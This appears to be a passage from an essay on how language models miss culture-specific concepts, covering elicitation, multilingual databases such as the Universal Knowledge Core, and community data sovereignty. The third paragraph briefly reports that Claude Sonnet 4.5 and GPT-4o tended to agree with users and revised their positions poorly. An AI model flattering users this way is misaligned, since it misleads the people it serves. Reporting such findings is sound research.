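If a model has a concept but doesn't use it, the easiest remedy is to elicit it better. Naming the country, asking in the local language, steering, and Zhang and colleagues' one-line instruction have each brought out knowledge in some tests. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that pretrained models already contain distinct value profiles for different populations, which developers could bring out without labeled examples. Developers would need to build such methods into their products, since users may not know what to ask for.

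If a dominant concept displaces the right one, developers can change the sample answers used in post-training, add recognition questions like those of Dierking and colleagues, or show more than one answer. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading translation tools now offer a correct version of the sentence about the younger brother as their second or third alternative. These alternatives help users who can tell which version is right.

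If a model lacks a concept, a user can define it in the prompt, though talkie's very simple Python programs are still the nearest thing to a test of how well that works. Models could also make it easier for users to correct them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that models should acknowledge the limits of their perspective, point out conflicts between values, and revise their position for good reasons rather than under pressure. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to agree with users and did poorly at this kind of revision.

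Training a model on new text has a longer-lasting effect than putting a definition in a prompt. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from a population as a simple way to represent it better. Extra text helped a small model learn the pronoun "xe", but more news reports in Hausa would probably teach a model little about family life.

The regional models Dorna and AfriqueQwen showed little sign of the expected advantage in the tests of taarof and Igbo culture. Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, came third of five models at writing kinship terms, though that test included Korean and so wasn't a fair test of an Indian model. None of these comparisons held the base model and the amount of training constant while changing only who wrote the training text.

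Communities can also build resources themselves. Bella and colleagues describe LiveLanguage, an initiative that helps local institutions build dictionaries and connect them to a shared database, the Universal Knowledge Core. The database can record that Swahili has no general word for rice, and it can include a concept found in only one language without forcing it under an English meaning. Work on kinship increased the number of kinship concepts in the database from a few dozen to over 250.

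Bella and colleagues compared several databases on 32 concepts in nine languages. An older database built on English meanings could represent 68 percent of the required connections for English but only about half for the Asian languages. The Universal Knowledge Core's design served all nine languages equally well, but its contents are less even. Although the Core covers more than 2,100 languages, only 7 percent of its dictionaries have more than 1,000 words, and its original hierarchy of concepts came from English.

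Bella and colleagues report results about a database, but they do not test whether a language model gives better answers after training on it or looking words up in it. A dictionary entry for *mama* might give a model the name without the expectations that go with it.

### Concepts that a community wants to keep

Some communities do not want outsiders to have their concepts, so developers cannot assume that collecting more of them is welcome. The Black women whom Patricia Hill Collins describes kept discussions of sexual violence within trusted circles for good reasons, and a developer who recorded those discussions to fill a gap in a model would wrong them in a new way. Bella and colleagues cite critics who call much research on low-resource languages neocolonial, because Western researchers set the goals and give native speakers only minor roles, such as checking data.

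One reply is data sovereignty, the principle that a community should control the data it produces and the data about it. Under LiveLanguage's policy, the local community sets a project's goals and keeps the intellectual property. It can use the results in its own schools or apps, and need not share them with LiveLanguage or publish them worldwide. Lockwood (2026) argues more broadly in *Equity Bias* that the people a system affects should be able to examine and contest the knowledge built into it. Lockwood's framework is a proposal, without results from a working system.

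Ownership leaves at least two problems unsolved. Once a community puts a dictionary on a public website, a crawler may copy it even if the license forbids it. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and the university or language center that signs the agreement may not speak for those with the least power. For example, if elders control a village's language project, the official dictionary might leave out younger women's word for the elders' behavior.

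If a community withholds a concept, general-purpose models will serve its members less well on that subject. It might partly make up for this by running a small model of its own, or by letting members explain the concept in private conversations if they trust the company that stores those conversations. Other groups want their concepts to spread. The phrase "sexual harassment" was useful to Farley's group only if officials and employers learned it too. The same community may want every model to learn one concept and no model to learn another, so permission to collect its language should not count as permission to collect everything said in it.
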